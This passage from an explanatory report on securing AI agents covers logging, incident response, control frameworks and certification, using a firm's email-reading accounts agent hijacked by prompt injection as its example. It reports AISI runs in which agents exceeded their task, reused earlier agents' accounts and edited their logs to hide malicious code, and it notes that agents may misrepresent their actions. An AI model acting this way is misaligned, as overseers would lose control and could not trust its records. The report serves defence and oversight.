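| Inputs the agent read | What could have influenced the action? | The email, its attachments and any notes from memory |
| Source of each input | Who wrote it? | The sender's full address, or the origin of the note |
| Tool requests and results | What did the model ask for, and what happened? | The old and new account numbers |
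| Versions in use | Has anything changed since? | The model, the instructions and the list of tools |
| Delegation chain | On whose authority did the agent act? | The finance manager's grant, and any sub-agent that used it |

ASD's ACSC recommends logging the tools an agent used, the information it retrieved, its use of memory and any changes to its privileges. The NCSC also advises keeping full transcripts and logs from the sandbox. For the accounts agent, the vendor holds most of these records and the firm holds the rest in its accounting package. If both sets of records include the same run number, an investigator can trace a changed account number back to the email that led to it. The firm should ask for access to the vendor's records in the contract and check how long they are kept, since the vendor might delete them after a week.

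Many agents also produce text that describes their reasoning. ASD's ACSC wants organisations to monitor this text but warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions. Investigators can use it to decide where to look, but the tool requests are better evidence of what the agent did.

A log is nearly worthless if the agent it records can edit it. AU-9 requires organisations to protect logs from unauthorised changes, and ASD's ACSC advises them to deny agents write access to logs and to hold any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. In the July runs, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after someone publicly challenged the malicious code.

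### Volume and privacy

Complete transcripts are long, partly because each request to the model repeats the context so far. If one run makes five requests of 10,000 tokens each, at roughly four characters per token, its transcript is about 200 kilobytes. An agent that handles 200 emails a day would produce 40 megabytes a day, or about 10 gigabytes in a working year, which is cheap to store. A company that receives 10,000 emails a day would need about 500 gigabytes a year.

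These records are harder to search than to store. According to ASD's ACSC, agents' logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes useful signals difficult to extract. The finance manager does not need to read transcripts routinely. The accounting package could produce a daily list of changed bank details and telephone numbers, and someone would open a transcript only when an entry looked wrong.

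Privacy is a better reason than cost to keep less transcript data. A full set of transcripts duplicates the mailbox, including people's names, telephone numbers and sometimes bank details, and the vendor's engineers may be able to read it. In FedRAMP's copy of the catalogue, AU-3(3) limits personal information in logs to the elements the organisation has identified in a privacy risk assessment. AU-14, which covers recording whole user sessions, requires the organisation to consult legal counsel.

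The firm could log a reference to each email and a hash of its text, and leave the email in the mailbox. The hash would show whether anyone had altered the message. This avoids keeping a second copy, but any investigation then depends on the mailbox, so the firm has to prevent staff and the agent from deleting messages for a fixed period. Thirty days would probably be too short, because a supplier may wait longer than that before chasing an unpaid invoice.

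### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC wants response plans to cover agent failures, misuse and loss of control. Suppose the finance manager sees the new account number on the daily list on Thursday, the day before the weekly payments.

The manager should stop the agent first. The NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can always "pull the plug", which according to Turner may mean cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the model as well as ending the program. The vendor controls all three for the accounts agent, but the firm controls the agent's user accounts in the email service and the accounting package, so the manager can disable both without waiting for the vendor's support desk. If the manager disabled only the one in the accounting package, the agent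 could keep emailing the fraudster.

The firm should then revoke the agent's credentials. Infosecurity Magazine lists API keys, OAuth grants, authenticated sessions and SSH keys (which programs use to sign in to remote servers) as credentials to consider. Revoking credentials shuts the attacker out after an ordinary account theft, but it may achieve much less after an injection, because the fraudster may never have had a credential. The email is still in the mailbox, and the agent could read it again with a new token. Someone therefore has to move the message out of the agent's reach and keep a copy as evidence.

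Undoing the changes is fairly easy if the log includes the old values. Restoring the whole accounting package from Monday's backup would also erase several days of genuine work, so the firm should reverse the agent's changes one at a time. It should check every change since the fraudster's first message, which may have been a request to update a telephone number weeks earlier. Sent emails are harder to undo, and the firm may have to contact the recipients. If the payment has gone out, the firm can only ask its bank to try to recover the money.

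The firm should also clean the agent's memory, which still contains the false note that the supplier has changed banks. If the agent later used that note, it may have saved a second one, for example that the new account is "already confirmed". Deleting only the first note would leave the second in place, with no visible link to the fraudster. If each note records its source, software can find every note that came from the email. Otherwise, the firm should restore the memory to its state before the email arrived, even though this also deletes the genuine notes saved since then.

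AISI's response in July shows how the clean-up can extend beyond the agent's own systems. Its staff ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned activity had already gone on for up to three days, because AISI had no live monitoring of the exercise and its general security monitoring caught the activity only after the fact. AISI then reviewed every run and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there. Some later agents had already found and reused accounts and files from an earlier one. The British firm should likewise search any shared folders and draft emails its agent could write to.

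Before the firm restarts the agent, the vendor should run the original email through a test copy many times, because one safe result is weak evidence. The firm should also remove the agent's permission to edit bank details if it still has it. The NCSC suggests running autonomous agents during office hours at first, when people can supervise them, and this is also a sensible way to restart one after an incident.

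## Control sets written or adapted for AI agents

The general catalogues allow the firm to protect its supplier records from a stranger's email, but they do not clearly require it. Since 2025, several organisations have tried to give more direct instructions, either by adapting an existing catalogue to AI or by writing a new list.

### Extending a catalogue or starting again

NIST adapts SP 800-53, its catalogue of controls, to particular kinds of system through overlays. An overlay can add or remove controls, change their wording, or fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities.

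The case for extending an existing catalogue is largely practical. In *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, a NIST webinar presentation, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) expect the controls for AI to "largely be similar to those required for any type of software". Many organisations already use SP 800-53, and their assessors can reuse existing procedures. Most of an agent is conventional software, so a separate catalogue would have to repeat the rules on servers, accounts and updates, and two teams might follow different rules for the same server.

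One reason to write a new list is that the general catalogues rest on the assumption that a user can tell the content of a document from an order. Someone who extends such a catalogue has to put each new problem under an existing heading, which may be a poor match. Someone who writes a new list can start with the ways attackers misuse agents, and can address developers and vendors, who make most of the decisions about an agent like the one in the accounts mailbox. However, few organisations have a reason to follow a new list until a customer, an insurer or a law requires it.

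Most of the organisations that advised NIST preferred extending existing frameworks to creating new ones. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that established security principles remain relevant but need adapting. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* found that the most common position was to add overlays or profiles for agents to existing frameworks. Amazon and Microsoft both took this position. Large suppliers have already paid to comply with those frameworks and would have to pay again for a new one, so their preference is only weak evidence that extension gives better security.

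### NIST's overlay project

NIST (2025) released a concept paper for AI overlays on 14 August 2025. According to MeriTalk, people at NIST's workshops had asked for guidance on specific controls because its broader Cybersecurity Framework was not detailed enough. The paper proposed overlays for five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and the work of AI developers.

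NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes agents as systems that make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. The accounts agent fits this description, but the concept paper's own example, according to ExecutiveGov, is an office assistant that helps with small tasks such as creating calendar entries.

NIST (2026) set out its method in an annotated outline for a January workshop. NIST starts with its published taxonomy of attacks on AI and matches the attacks to controls in SP 800-53. It then works out which of those controls an organisation should already have, and tailors the selected controls to the use case. The outline covers predictive AI, which estimates future outcomes from past data. NIST chose to write that volume first and leave agents until last.

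In the outline, NIST assumes that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline of SP 800-53. This keeps the overlay short, and the overlay may even include an enhancement without its base control. The assumption is often reasonable for a US agency. The British firm, however, has only the five Cyber Essentials controls, which cover much less than the moderate baseline, so an overlay would add to a baseline the firm has not implemented. NIST asked reviewers to suggest alternatives and said it would revisit the assumption.

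The outline contains 11 worked examples. The table shows some of those most relevant to an agent.

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | What NIST adds for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Yes | The rule covers machine identities, including AI agents, as well as people |
| CM-4, impact analyses | Yes | A minor configuration change can significantly alter a model's behaviour |
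| SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | No | Tests can look for places where an attacker could introduce data to extract more |
| SI-3(8), detect unauthorised commands | No | Software should check inputs for system commands |
| SI-4(2), automated monitoring | Yes | Tools should identify attempts to subvert the model |

In all 11 examples, NIST tailored the discussion, which explains a control without adding requirements. In one example, on vulnerability scanning, it also filled in a value that the control leaves open, calling for scans after significant changes to the model. It did not reword any requirement. If the agent volume follows the same pattern, it will explain an agency's existing duties better but add few new ones.

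### What the outline means for untrusted input

One of the outline's two use cases involves text written by outsiders. A company uses predictive AI to scan job applicants' résumés, estimate how well each person would perform and automate the first round of screening. A dishonest applicant could try to word a résumé to influence the result. The damage is limited because the system produces a prediction and has no tool for editing the company's records.

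For SI-3(8), NIST suggests checking inputs for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This is sensible for commands with a recognisable syntax, but it would be poor advice for an agent, for the reasons the NCSC's David C gave a month earlier. NIST has not applied the comparison to agents, and it would be better to leave it out of the agent volume.

The outline lists nearly 50 further controls that NIST may include, among them input validation (SI-10) and output filtering (SI-15), but not AC-4, which covers information flow. NIST describes the list as incomplete. Flow rules matter a great deal for an agent, though less for a system that only makes predictions, and NIST could cover them without creating a new control. The table uses the structure that NIST proposes for overlay entries, but its content is hypothetical.

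| Part of the entry | Possible content for an agent that reads outside email |
|---|---|
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Stage of the AI life cycle | Deployment and maintenance |
| Assumption | The system records which values came from outside text |
| Value to fill in: the flow policy | Staff must confirm any bank details or telephone number from outside text before it enters a supplier record |
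| Discussion | A firewall that only restricts connections does not enforce this policy |
| Related attack | Indirect prompt injection |

AC-4 lets the organisation choose its flow policy. An entry like this would show organisations and their assessors that the control also applies to the values an agent handles. This is a good argument for extension, but organisations will benefit only if somebody writes the entry.

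Pillitteri and Vassilev point out that any interested group, not just NIST, can write an overlay. An association of accounting software vendors, for example, could publish one for agents that edit supplier records. It would be voluntary, like NIST's own overlays. NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like.

### The change of name and the missing agent overlay

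On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* attributes the change to the executive order of 29 September that required federal agencies to use the new term. The new name does not mean that the overlays now cover more powerful systems. NIST did not change its earlier documents, so the project appears under both names.

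NIST updated the project page that day but had not published an agent overlay there. The page still described both agent use cases as proposed, and its newest overlay text was the January outline on predictive AI.

The project has also fallen behind its timetable. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January it planned to release drafts of the general volume and the predictive AI volume by the end of June, but it announced neither on its October page. NIST hopes to finish all five volumes in 2027 if it has the resources. The agent volume, NISTIR 8605D, is the last, and organisations that install agents before it is finished will have to adapt SP 800-53 themselves.

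### Other extensions

The Center for Internet Security also extended its existing list. In April 2026 it published guides for language models, agents and the Model Context Protocol, the standard that connects agents to outside tools. It makes sense to treat the protocol separately, since a firm may know its agent well but know very little about who runs the servers the agent connects to. An organisation can use the guides alongside the CIS Controls, which are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them.

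Singapore's government has its own certification scheme called Cyber Essentials, separate from the British one. In 2025 its Cyber Security Agency expanded the scheme to include AI security, so a basic national scheme can evidently cover the subject. But AI security can include both staff who paste confidential files into a chatbot and agents that act on strangers' emails, so a customer who relies on the Singaporean certificate should ask which of these the assessor considered.

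### New lists

The British government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. It contains 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal, and it names indirect prompt injection as one of the risks that set AI apart from other software. The code is voluntary, so even its firmest provisions, which use the word "shall", apply only to organisations that choose to follow it.

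Two of these provisions are relevant to the accounts mailbox. Developers and operators must check and sanitise inputs, which is as difficult for ordinary language as it is under SI-10. They must also limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs to function, and assess the risk of those permissions. The limit has the same weakness as least privilege in SP 800-53, because it depends on how the finance manager defines the agent's task. The risk assessment is more useful because it gives someone a reason to ask what would happen if the agent made that change at a fraudster's request.

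ETSI, a European standards body, developed the code into EN 304 223, a standard that, according to its title, sets baseline requirements for AI models and systems. A standard of this kind is not binding by itself, but a customer can easily write it into a contract. This gives it an advantage over a government code, especially for a buyer with suppliers in several countries. Both documents cover AI in general, so a vendor could follow them closely and still have to work out how they apply to an agent with access to tools and a mailbox.

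The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* is more specific. OWASP is a non-profit best known for its lists of common weaknesses in web applications. The first entry on its agent list is goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects an agent's objectives, for example through instructions in a document the agent reads. Other entries include misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, poisoned memory, and attacks that exploit people's trust in an agent.

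The list recommends ways to reduce each risk but sets no requirements. A developer can use it to plan tests or to explain to a manager why an agent that reads email needs unusual precautions. It is harder to use in a contract, because "we considered goal hijacking" is a much weaker promise than "no value from an email can enter the bank details field".

### Advice from the security agencies

The joint guidance that ASD's ACSC and its partners published in May 2026 keeps AI security within established frameworks, so it favours extending them, at least in principle. An appendix lists ordinary precautions to take before installing any agent. But most of the document is a new set of practices for agents, grouped by whether the reader designs, develops, deploys or operates them. For untrusted input, the agencies recommend validating everything an agent receives, filtering out injected instructions,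 and considering how far each data source can be trusted. They describe input controls as a partial remedy.

Their most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They leave each organisation to decide which tasks qualify. They also suggest considering other solutions first, including dropping a low-value process. The British firm, for example, could use a web form for new bank details.

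Many organisations will find the restriction hard to follow. According to the guidance, agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence, where few tasks are low-risk. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called agentic AI a potential "force multiplier for cyber defenders" while repeating its warning about the risks. A defensive agent typically has powerful access and reads logs that attackers can write to, as in the case Check Point's Adrien Merveille described. The two positions are compatible if organisations start with minor tasks and expand slowly, as the May guidance recommends, but the agencies do not say what evidence would justify giving an agent a sensitive task.

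The NCSC issued interim advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC wants organisations to ask how much autonomy a system needs and to examine what could go wrong with its prompts, tools and networks. It warns them not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. It also gives separate advice for higher-risk deployments, which is more realistic than the May restriction because some organisations will give agents risky work whatever the agencies recommend.

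The advice is only an interim blog post. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the centre is working with partners on formal guidance to replace it. Anyone who cites the August post in a policy or contract should therefore check whether the NCSC has issued that guidance, and avoid wording that ties the contract to the post.

In October, three American agencies published a document on incidents with ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies were NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The document introduces the term "SI control incident" for significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's policies or controls. An action counts as instructed if the instruction came from the operator or from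 "any adversarial source", including a prompt injection.

Under this definition, AISI's July runs would probably qualify as control incidents, because the agents exceeded their task without an outsider telling them to. The fraudulent change to the supplier's bank details would not, because the fraudster's email prompted it. The distinction helps investigators, who need to know whether to look for an attacker. But if a firm sets up its AI incident reporting around the new term, an agent hijacked by prompt injection would fall outside that procedure, and the ordinary cybersecurity procedure might miss it because nobody had stolen a password or installed malware. The firm should have at least one procedure that covers both cases.

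The table compares what the main documents ask for.

| Document | Approach | What it asks about untrusted input |
|---|---|---|
| NIST overlays | Extends SP 800-53 | Examples for predictive AI include checks for commands; no agent volume yet |
| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 | New requirements for AI in general | Sanitise inputs; limit permissions and assess their risk |
| OWASP Top 10 for agents | New list of risks | Treat hijacking of the agent's goals as a leading risk |
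| Joint guidance, May 2026 | Advice for use within existing frameworks | Validate and filter inputs; consider how trustworthy each source is |
| NCSC interim advice, August 2026 | Temporary advice on agents | Examine threats to prompts and tools; do not rely on the model's safeguards alone |

None of these documents binds a private firm by itself. If the British firm wants its vendor to follow one, it has to put that in the contract. It will get a clearer commitment if the contract lists the measures it needs instead of just naming the document.

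### A study of 16 frameworks

Nguyen and colleagues also used their list of threats, which includes the approval problems described earlier, to compare 16 security frameworks for AI. They grouped 193 threats into nine categories, such as injection, memory poisoning and data leakage. They scored each framework against each threat on a three-point scale and expected a satisfactory framework to average at least 2.

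OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the project behind the Top 10, came first with 65.3% coverage. A toolkit from the US defence department's digital and AI office scored best for the development and operation of agents. Across all 16 frameworks, the weakest categories were non-determinism (an agent may act differently in the same situation), with an average score of 1.231, and data leakage, with 1.340. Five threats were not covered by any framework.

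Nguyen and colleagues also state that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category. This seems to contradict the 65.3%. The most likely explanation is that the scale runs from 1 to 3 and that the percentage is the average score divided by the maximum. OWASP's average would then be

0.653 × 3 ≈ 1.96,

which is just below the expected 2. On such a scale, a framework that ignored every threat would still score 1 out of 3, or 33%. Measured from that minimum, OWASP's result is

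(1.96 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1) ≈ 48%,

or slightly less than half of the available marks.

The two claims are also compatible if "majority coverage" means the maximum score on most of the threats in a category. A framework that partly addressed all 193 threats, scoring 2 on each, would have 66.7% coverage without fully addressing any of them. On either reading, 65.3% does not mean that OWASP's material covers about two-thirds of the threats.

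The list of threats is a more serious weakness than the percentages. Nguyen and colleagues had a generative AI model produce about 1,700 candidate threats from a long technical description of agent systems, and later organised these into the 193. They mention validation by domain experts in their abstract, but in their account of the method they describe an initial review by one certified professional. Some of the threats also overlap. Several describe approval screens that hide what a tool does, and if each counts separately, a framework could gain or lose marks several times for a single rule on approval screens.

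The instructions to the model probably also lowered the scores of older frameworks. They required an explanation of how each threat differed from risks already documented for single AI models, so that the list would not repeat what NIST's publications address. This is a reasonable way to find new threats but a poor basis for comparing frameworks, because it removes much of what general frameworks cover before the scoring begins and favours material written specifically for agents, such as OWASP's.

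The scores are the group's judgements. The study began as a response to a NIST request for information, and part of its threat survey is unfinished. It focuses on systems with several agents, whereas the accounts mailbox has one. The low averages are plausible evidence that existing frameworks barely address some problems specific to agents, but the ranking is less reliable. The study measures only what the frameworks discuss, so a firm could follow the highest-scoring one and still let a stranger's email change a supplier's bank details.

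## What an assessment tests and what a certificate shows

A customer who relies on the British firm will probably see its certificate but never its accounts agent. How much the customer can learn from the certificate depends on what evidence the assessor examined. Some assessors only read a firm's answers to questions, while others test its devices or review months of records.

### Questionnaires and hands-on tests

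For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, a firm fills in an online questionnaire. IASME's *CE 2026 Question Set* (2026) requires an answer to every question and approval from a board member, the owner or someone equivalent. An assessor marks the answers but doesn't test the firm's systems. According to IASME, since April 2026 a firm automatically fails if its answers show that it hasn't turned on MFA for a cloud service that offers it, or that it doesn't install critical updates within 14 days.

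The accounts agent is in scope because firms cannot exclude cloud services. But the assessor learns about the agent only if the person answering thinks of it, and an IT manager may not know that the finance manager has created two accounts for a program. If a firm writes its own agent, the agent's code may not be assessed, even though its accounts are, because IASME treats bespoke software components as out of scope.

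Only 2% of applicants fail, according to NCSC's *Annual Review 2024*. The rate is probably low largely because firms can read the questions in advance and fix problems before they submit, though lenient marking would have the same effect. The figure predates the new automatic failures.

Cyber Essentials Plus adds hands-on tests. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials Plus Test Specification v3.2*, dated April 2025, has five:

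1. Scan the firm's internet addresses for weak services.
2. Scan a sample of devices for missing fixes that vendors released more than 14 days ago.
3. Try to deliver malware by email and through the browser.
4. Watch users sign in to cloud services, to see whether they need a second factor.
5. Watch an ordinary user try to run an administrative process.

One failed test normally fails the whole assessment, although IASME can excuse marginal problems in fewer than 5% of the tests.

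The third test is the most relevant to the accounts mailbox. The assessor first sends a simple email with no attachment to confirm that messages arrive. The assessor then sends more emails, each with a test file attached, and watches a user try to open the files. Some of the files contain inert malware samples, which the firm's software has to block. No one checks what the recipient does after reading the first email, although plain emails are the dangerous kind for the accounts agent because the fraudster needs only words.

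The sign-in test also suits people better than programs. A user opens a private browser window and the assessor checks whether the service asks for a second factor, but the agent's program presents a token and is never asked for one. The assessor may not test the agent's account at all, because NCSC asks for at least one ordinary and one administrative account per cloud service. If the firm's email service has 41 ordinary accounts, 40 for staff and one for the agent, an assessor who picks one at random has about a 2% chance of choosing the agent's. NCSC also wants samples to be representative, which is a good reason to include the one account that works differently from the rest.

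IASME found that a small number of firms had cheated by installing missing updates only on the devices in the sample. A firm that fails the update test is now retested on the original devices and a new random sample, and if it fails again, it loses its basic certificate as well. If a set of hostile test emails were published, a vendor could cheat in the same way by instructing its agent to refuse only those emails.

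### Risk decisions and records

An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor starts from the firm's own risk assessment and Statement of Applicability, which cover a boundary the firm has set. The auditor checks that the firm followed its own method, and interviews staff and looks at records to see whether the controls are in use. Certificates normally last three years, with shorter audits in between.

The agent is in scope if it falls within that boundary. If the risk assessment omits an agent that can edit bank details, a good auditor would ask why. But the standard allows a firm to accept a risk. If the finance manager has recorded the danger of a fraudulent change and the responsible person has accepted it, the firm can keep its certificate without removing the agent's permission to edit bank details. The auditor does not test the agent by attacking it, but can ask for the results if the firm has arranged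 such a test.

In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant assesses the controls a company has designed to meet the criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report covers how well they worked over a period, often three to twelve months, and describes any exceptions the accountant found. The agent's vendor is more likely to have a SOC 2 report than the firm is.

The accountant might, for example, take 25 changes to the agent's instructions and check that someone approved each one. If 10% of all changes lacked approval, the sample would contain at least one unapproved change about 93% of the time (1 − 0.9^25). Sampling is much less likely to catch rare events. If one of 1,000 changes to supplier records is fraudulent, a random sample of 25 has a 2.5% chance of including it, and even then the record would look normal.

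| Assessment | Main evidence | Is the accounts agent in scope? | Does anyone send it hostile text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | Answers approved at board level | Yes, but the firm has to mention it | No |
| Cyber Essentials Plus | Scans and observed tests on a sample | Yes, but its accounts may not be in the sample | No; the test emails carry files |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Risk assessment, Statement of Applicability, interviews and records | If it falls within the firm's chosen boundary | Only if the firm arranges it |
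| SOC 2 Type 2 | Sampled records from a period | If the vendor's report covers the agent service | Only if the vendor has made such tests one of its controls |

### Yes-or-no checks and models

A yes-or-no check suits a firewall rule. An assessor can read the rule to confirm that it blocks connections to a certain port, and the result holds until someone changes the configuration. A model that refuses to act on one fraudulent email may act on a reworded version, or on the same email another day, so a test can only estimate how often it fails.

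Suppose a tester sends the accounts agent 300 malicious emails and all of them fail. If each has probability *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

A perfect score is therefore compatible with an attack success rate of about 1%. At that rate, 100 malicious emails would lead to one fraudulent change on average. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same rate, so a buyer can check a vendor's claim without a calculator.

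| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound applies only to attacks like those the tester tried. If the tester wrote ten emails and reworded each of them 30 times, the 300 attempts may provide little more evidence than ten, which would put the bound closer to 26%. A skilled attacker looks for an email unlike any of the ten, as CAISI did with its new attacks, and the bound doesn't cover such an email.

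A model update also voids the figure, because the tester measured a different agent. A new tool or a rewritten instruction can do the same. Cyber Essentials certificates are valid for 12 months, according to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials management information* (2024), and a vendor may change models several times a year. A useful test report would therefore name the model version, the instructions and tools in use, and the kinds of attack the tester tried.

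Yes-or-no checks still work for limits enforced outside the model. Cyber Essentials Plus already has a similar check in its fifth test, where an ordinary user tries something that needs administrative rights and the system should block it. For an agent, an assessor could ask the firm to sign in with the agent's account and try to change a supplier's bank details. If the accounting package blocks the change, no email can get it made through that account, even if the email misleads the model.

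### Do certified firms have fewer incidents?

Certificates may still protect firms against ordinary attacks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the scheme awarded 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026, 20% more than the year before. That total counts some firms twice. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) points out that a firm needs a basic certificate before it can get a Plus one, so the 15,185 Plus certificates belong to firms already among the 46,245 with basic certificates. Counting each firm once, about 7.4% of small employers are certified, compared with 52% of large ones. Nearly three-quarters of the basic certificates were renewals, which suggests that firms find the scheme worth paying for, or that their customers expect it.

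The government's main evidence that the scheme works is that certified organisations make 92% fewer insurance claims. Earlier figures were lower. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* reported that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to need to claim. Its 2023 review gave 80%, which Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) traces to claims data from 2022. The 92% figure had appeared by 3 September 2024, when IASME announced its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. The announcement gives no sample size, period or comparison group, and the NCSC credits the figure to "research from insurers".

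In October 2024 the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, cited the 92% figure in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* as proof that the scheme improves security. A later UK government press release gives 92% as the figure for "last year". This is probably the 2024 figure repeated, since two years are unlikely to produce exactly the same result.

Taken at face value, the figures imply that the claim rate of certified organisations fell from 40% of the uncertified rate to 8% in about two years. The five controls didn't change nearly enough to explain a fivefold improvement. The earlier figure (a claim rate 60% lower) also covered only small and medium-sized firms, and the data or the method may have changed between the three figures.

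The 80% figure has the clearest basis, because it compares certified firms with uncertified holders of the same insurance policy. But the two groups may have obtained the policy differently. Pye Tait Consulting explains that a British organisation with turnover under £20 million can opt into £25,000 of cover when it certifies the whole organisation. A firm that gets the policy with its certificate may forget about it or claim on a larger policy, whereas a firm that bought it separately presumably thought it might need the cover. Certified firms could therefore make fewer claims even if certification prevented no attacks.

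Selection is the bigger problem, since firms that seek a certificate may already be more careful than the rest. Pye Tait Consulting raises this possibility too: firms in its survey thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. Suppose careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless firms 10%, with or without a certificate. If 95% of certified firms and 30% of uncertified firms are careful, then

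- certified: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%
- uncertified: 0.30 × 1% + 0.70 × 10% = 7.3%

Certified firms would make 80% fewer claims even if the certificate had no effect. For selection alone to produce a 92% difference, careless firms would have to be more than ten times as likely to claim as careful ones. The controls therefore probably prevent some attacks, but the published figures don't show how many.

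The wealth manager St James's Place provides a better test, because its partner firms had less choice about getting certified. It asked more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and NCSC reports an 80% fall in security incidents. A fall across the whole network is hard to explain by careful firms volunteering first. But this is a before-and-after comparison, so other security improvements over the same period may have contributed.

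Pye Tait Consulting also cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the technical controls mitigated 99% of the internet-originating vulnerabilities examined. This strongly supports patching and firewalls, but a fraudulent email with a new account number can work without exploiting such a vulnerability. The insurance figures date from 2024 or earlier, before many small firms had agents, so they cannot show whether a certified firm's agent is safer than an uncertified firm's.

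SolarWinds, an American software company, is a possible counterexample. It reportedly held security certificates while attackers were hiding malicious code in updates to its Orion product, an attack that became public in December 2020. The claim is unconfirmed and hard to interpret without the certificates. A certificate for one of the company's online services, for example, might not have covered the systems that built Orion. Even if a certificate did cover them, one breach would not show that certification fails to reduce breaches overall.

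### Assessments aimed at AI

CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security companies, has a new standard for testing systems built on language models. Professional Security reports that the standard sets requirements for testing companies, which can undergo an independent assessment to show that they comply. Because the accreditation applies to the tester, it should help the British firm find someone competent to attack its agent, but the agent may still fail.

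ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the management-system approach to AI. An organisation assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, then chooses controls and reviews them. A vendor with this certificate ought to have a procedure for considering prompt injection, but, as with ISO/IEC 27001, it may have followed the procedure and accepted the risk.

AIUC-1 comes closer to what the firm needs because it is a standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also works on insurance for agents, introduced it in 2025. It combines an audit of the vendor's safeguards with adversarial tests that are repeated while the certificate is valid. Repeating the tests reduces the problem of model updates, though a result can still go out of date between rounds. The firm would also have to ask whether the tested agent had tools and instructions like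 those of the agent it plans to use. An agent that only answers questions might pass easily, and its result might reveal little about an agent that edits bank details.

A product that controls agents can have its own assessment. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* describes one from November 2026. The British company FIOR sells a gateway that checks each action an agent attempts and blocks those outside the customer's policy. Another company, NCC Group, evaluated 72 security claims about the gateway using an NCSC method. In this method, assessors review the vendor's evidence and grade each claim as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption. NCC Group found no unmet claims and one area of doubt, which was whether people with disabilities could use the product securely.

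The result applies only to version 26.2 and is not a certification. The assessment tests whether the product can protect itself. It does not establish that every advertised security function works or that the gateway stops every kind of malicious agent behaviour. The full report is more useful to a buyer than the label. According to Biometric Update, FIOR maintains that no information leaves the customer's organisation. However, the report documents connections to a server that FIOR hosts and does not specify what data they carry.

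NCC Group assessed the gateway, not customers' agents or the rules customers set for them. If the British firm installed it with a policy that allowed the agent to edit supplier records, the gateway would let the fraudster's account number through.
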